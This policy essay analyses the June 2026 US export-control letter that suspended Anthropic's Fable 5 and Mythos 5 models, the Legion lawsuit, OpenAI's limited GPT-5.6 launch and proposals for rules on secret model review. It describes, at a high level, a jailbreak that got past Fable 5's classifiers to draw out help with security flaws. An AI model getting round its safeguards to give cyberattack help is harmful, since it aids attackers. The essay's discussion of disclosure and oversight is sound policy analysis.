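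The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and took effect immediately because it was an "is informed" letter. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Dario Amodei that Anthropic needed permission to export either model or to provide it to foreign nationals anywhere, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

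Under the letter's definition, the restriction did not cover lawful permanent residents, so a French citizen with a green card could use Fable 5 in Boston but a French colleague on a work visa could not. Even checking passports would not have been enough to tell which of Anthropic's users were allowed access. Anthropic suspended both models within hours, which cut off its American customers too.

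On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5, ahead of Fable 5, to a group of more than 100 American institutions. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than the public Fable 5, but Anthropic already knew who its users were, whereas it didn't know who was using Fable 5.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day, after 19 days off the market. Foreign partners in Project Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still coordinating their access with the government.

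Officials did not publish the terms on which they lifted the order. Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique in the Amazon report, and on 30 June it also announced several commitments, without calling them conditions:

- It would give government testers early access to models that significantly advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help.
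- It would promptly tell officials about serious jailbreaks and let them read its reports on misuse before publication.
- It would set up teams for joint research and provide a significant amount of computing power.
- It would join the clearinghouse and work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic said that some of this continued nearly two years of cooperation with the government on testing. Still, for a whole class of future models, the company had publicly promised the kind of access that the order of 2 June had left voluntary.

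### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The government's explanation has come mostly from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. According to Sacks, as Rozenshtein reports, a "highly credible trusted partner" of both the government and Anthropic demonstrated the jailbreak. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the export order reluctantly, as a last resort, after the company refused. He also said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product before safety.

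Anthropic says a tester found a narrow jailbreak that revealed a handful of minor flaws. It says the government knew about them before Fable 5 came out and that other public models could also find them.

Anthropic's later test supports this last claim, because weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, matched what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report.

This is good evidence about marginal risk, because if a Chinese model could do everything in the report, an American export order could not keep that help from a foreign attacker. But Anthropic ran the test itself, after the fact, on flaws it already knew about. The results show that Amazon obtained ordinary help. They are much weaker evidence of what a skilled attacker could have obtained by developing the same technique further, which is probably what worried officials.

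The government's own testers seem to have been less alarmed than Sacks. Anthropic reported that CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, praised the original safeguards. If that report is accurate, CAISI was impressed by what another part of the department had treated as an emergency.

The jailbreak also can't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Its vetted users already worked with fewer safeguards, so a way past Fable 5's classifiers made no difference to them. Officials were separately worried about Mythos because some of Anthropic's foreign partners had close links to China. That would justify an order covering particular partners, but hardly one covering every foreigner.

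Anthropic did not say in its 30 June account whether it had refused to act when officials first asked. The answer matters a good deal in judging the order, because withdrawing a product is ordinary regulation if its maker has refused to repair it, but much harder to defend if the maker has not had a proper chance to do so.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Rozenshtein published his analysis on 15 June, when nobody outside the dispute had seen the letter. He thought the legal authority was plausible, at least compared with the Pentagon's attempt earlier that year to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which he considered dubious. As far as he knew, the government had never before enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model.

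Bloomberg published the letter the next day, so the essay in the Harvard Law Review could examine the grounds Commerce had relied on, which fit the order poorly.

| Provision | Role in the dispute | What it covers | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 744.22 of the export regulations | Commerce relied on it | Military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela | The order applied to foreigners from every country, and Commerce named no military-intelligence use |
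| Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code | Commerce relied on it | Temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security | It doesn't establish that using a hosted model is an export |
| Section 734.13 of the export regulations | Defines an export | Among other things, the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States | Users receive answers, never the weights or the source code |
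| Section 734.7 of the export regulations | Possible defence for Anthropic | An exemption for software that is already widely available | Anthropic sold access to Fable 5 but never distributed the model |

The possible defence is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's strongest argument against the order, which is that a customer who types a question never receives the model. To claim the exemption, Anthropic would have to argue that the public already had the software. Lawyers often argue such points in the alternative, but a judge might not find the two persuasive together.

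The two analyses disagree less than they seem to. Rozenshtein also doubted that remote use counts as an export. Under his narrower theory about dangerous answers, the legality of a ban on all foreign use depended on whether Anthropic's filters worked, and so on the disputed facts of the jailbreak. Commerce had not used this theory, though it was the most promising one. Its order put the licence requirement on the two models by name and did not mention their answers.

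Other laws would not have worked much better. The Treasury already uses sanctions to keep certain cloud services from Russia, but Congress has exempted "informational materials" from that power, and an AI model's answers may well qualify. An emergency order on communications technology was designed for foreign imports, so it would be an odd basis for controlling the export of an American product.

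#### The lawsuit

On 23 June, Anthropic's customer Legion, a US company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government. Some of Legion's developers are Canadians who work from Canada. The company had built its product around Fable 5 and said that losing the model overnight caused it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that the government had gone beyond the export control statute and that Fable 5 was protected as informational material. Anthropic did not sue. Its spokesperson told Business Standard that the company was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter quickly.

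The government lifted the order a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted before a judge could rule on the main question. The court appears not to have ruled by early December. Bernstein's challenge to the encryption rules and the Dutch case about Fouchier's paper ended in much the same way. In all three cases, the authorities gave the researcher or company what it needed but kept the disputed power. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, had asked what would stop the government from imposing such an order on another company, "like OpenAI".

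### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had described its plans for GPT-5.6 to officials and intended to launch the model openly. On 26 June, three days after Rothrock's lawsuit, it instead released the model only to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The government had sent no letter, but OpenAI said it was limiting the release at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" and promised general availability as fast as possible. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

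| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Required a licence, by confidential letter | Asked for a limited launch |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who kept access | Nobody at first, then some American institutions for Mythos 5 | A small group known to the government |
| Delay for the public | 19 days without Fable 5 | About two weeks |
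| What a court could review | The letter and the law behind it | Very little, because OpenAI had agreed |

The request did much less damage than the order. Nobody had built a product on GPT-5.6, so no customer suddenly lost anything, and the partners could use the model while officials decided. If a government is going to restrict a model, it is better to do so before the launch.

But a request leaves almost nothing to challenge. OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, and the Center for American Progress argues that this made the government's programme voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation, which has different politics, reached the same view in *What Should Be Done* (2026), and took the two cases as confirming an earlier prediction that the order of 2 June would create an involuntary approval system. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser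 to the Biden administration, called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico quoted by PYMNTS.

The Center for American Progress slightly overstates the case in calling the export order a stark contradiction of the June promise not to require licences. Trump's text says only that its section on AI models doesn't authorize anyone to require them. Commerce used a different law, so it broke the spirit of the promise but not its wording. That distinction probably wouldn't reassure a developer deciding whether to trust the voluntary review.

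### Effects on defenders, allies and disclosure

#### Defenders

Partners that had Mythos 5 lost access to it for at least two weeks. The cutoff came ten days after Trump had told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such models. The immediate harm was probably small, because the letter named only the two newest models and a short break in finding new flaws would hardly have slowed repairs when there was already a backlog of reports.

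The lasting harm is that defenders can't rely on the tool. A hospital that builds its security around a hosted model has to plan for losing access to it on a Friday evening. A sensible manager would keep a second model ready, either one from another company or an open-weight model on the hospital's own computers, which would keep running even if the government ordered its developer to cut off access.

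#### Allies

The order treated a Canadian programmer and a Russian intelligence officer alike. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals sell their models abroad. In India the suspension strengthened calls for home-grown AI, and Business Today's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 ban sparks lawsuit against US Commerce Department* linked it to the government's backing for 12 AI projects. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, also written from India, observed that Washington had shaped the release of two of the world's most powerful models within weeks of the June order.

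This is evidence of alarm more than of lost customers. Many governments wanted their own models well before June, and a programme announced after the suspension may have had little to do with it. Still, the episode gave them an argument that is hard to rebut: a country that depends on American models can lose them for reasons unrelated to anything it has done.

Conner (2026) pointed out in October, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, that it was also unclear whether the secret framework stops developers from showing unreleased models to foreign governments. If it does, there must be exceptions, because Britain's AISI tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release in November.

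#### Willingness to disclose risks

The suspension began with responsible testing by researchers at Amazon, which is both a major investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power. They found a weakness that Anthropic could then repair, but their report also led to the removal of a product that Amazon itself sells. The next company to find a jailbreak in a partner's model therefore has a reason to keep its report vague or keep it from officials.

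Coordinated disclosure would have given a software maker weeks to fix a reported flaw. Anthropic had at most three days between the release and the letter, though according to Sacks it had a chance to act and declined. A rule could give developers a short, fixed period to repair a reported jailbreak before the government intervenes, which would protect people who report in good faith. Officials could keep an exception for jailbreaks that criminals are already using.

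So far there is little sign that developers have stopped disclosing problems. Anthropic promised to tell the government more and began taking outsiders' reports of jailbreaks through a public programme. In September OpenAI publicly gave Astra its highest rating for cyber risk. But developers don't announce that they are hiding a problem, so the public record will always make them look more open than they are. Reviews under the framework don't help outsiders check, because the results can stay secret.

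### Who should decide

Almost everyone in this dispute thinks the government should have some power over a dangerous model. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued in an essay that officials should be able to block a model if third-party assessment found unacceptable risks. The Center for American Progress, which is highly critical of Trump, accepts that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, also regards security review before release as reasonable in principle. They object to the government having this power without published rules.

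The argument for leaving the decision to officials is that a letter takes effect in a day, while Congress may need years, and that some evidence about cyberattacks can't be made public. This is a fair argument for emergencies, but a weaker reason to keep the ordinary rules secret months later.

The counterargument is that officials who can decide in secret can play favourites. Amodei had asked in his essay for protection against this. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and its head, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export order. Officials reportedly had no plans at the time to treat comparable models the same way. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggest that Anthropic was not the only target, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order. The Center for American Progress describes a more extreme hypothetical in which a president lets his own party's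 national committee use a new model before an election and keeps it from the other party. No such case is known, but under a secret framework the public might not find out about one.

De Mooy's remedy comes from the encryption controls. Those rules published a key length, so companies could work out their obligations, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. Officials could similarly publish the level of computing power or capability that triggers a review and keep the tests classified. But capability is harder to measure than key length. A developer may not know that its model can write exploits until the model is nearly finished, and the amount of computing used in training is only a rough guide. Still, with even a rough public threshold, most companies could confirm that they have nothing to worry about, which they can't do with the secret one.

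Rozenshtein and the Center for American Progress both want Congress to set the rules. The Center would let a president restrict a model temporarily, provided that the administration disclosed the restriction, the developer could challenge it in court and Congress could overturn it. Anthropic also asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. Under rules like these, Commerce could still have acted on 12 June, but it would have had to justify the order in court.

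### Steps to December 2026

Congress had passed no such law by early December. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require developers to report more safety incidents and to accept audits when they use AI to build new models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, went further and proposed letting the government halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk.

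The administration preferred agreements with companies. On 3 December its AI task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had signed a voluntary safety accord in September. The companies agreed to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

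These controls are mostly meant to catch models that break into systems unexpectedly, a problem that became more pressing after the Hugging Face attack. They do not cover a model that works as intended for the wrong customer, but Commerce can still respond to that case with another letter like the one of 12 June. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker of the House in January, said in October that he might create a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.
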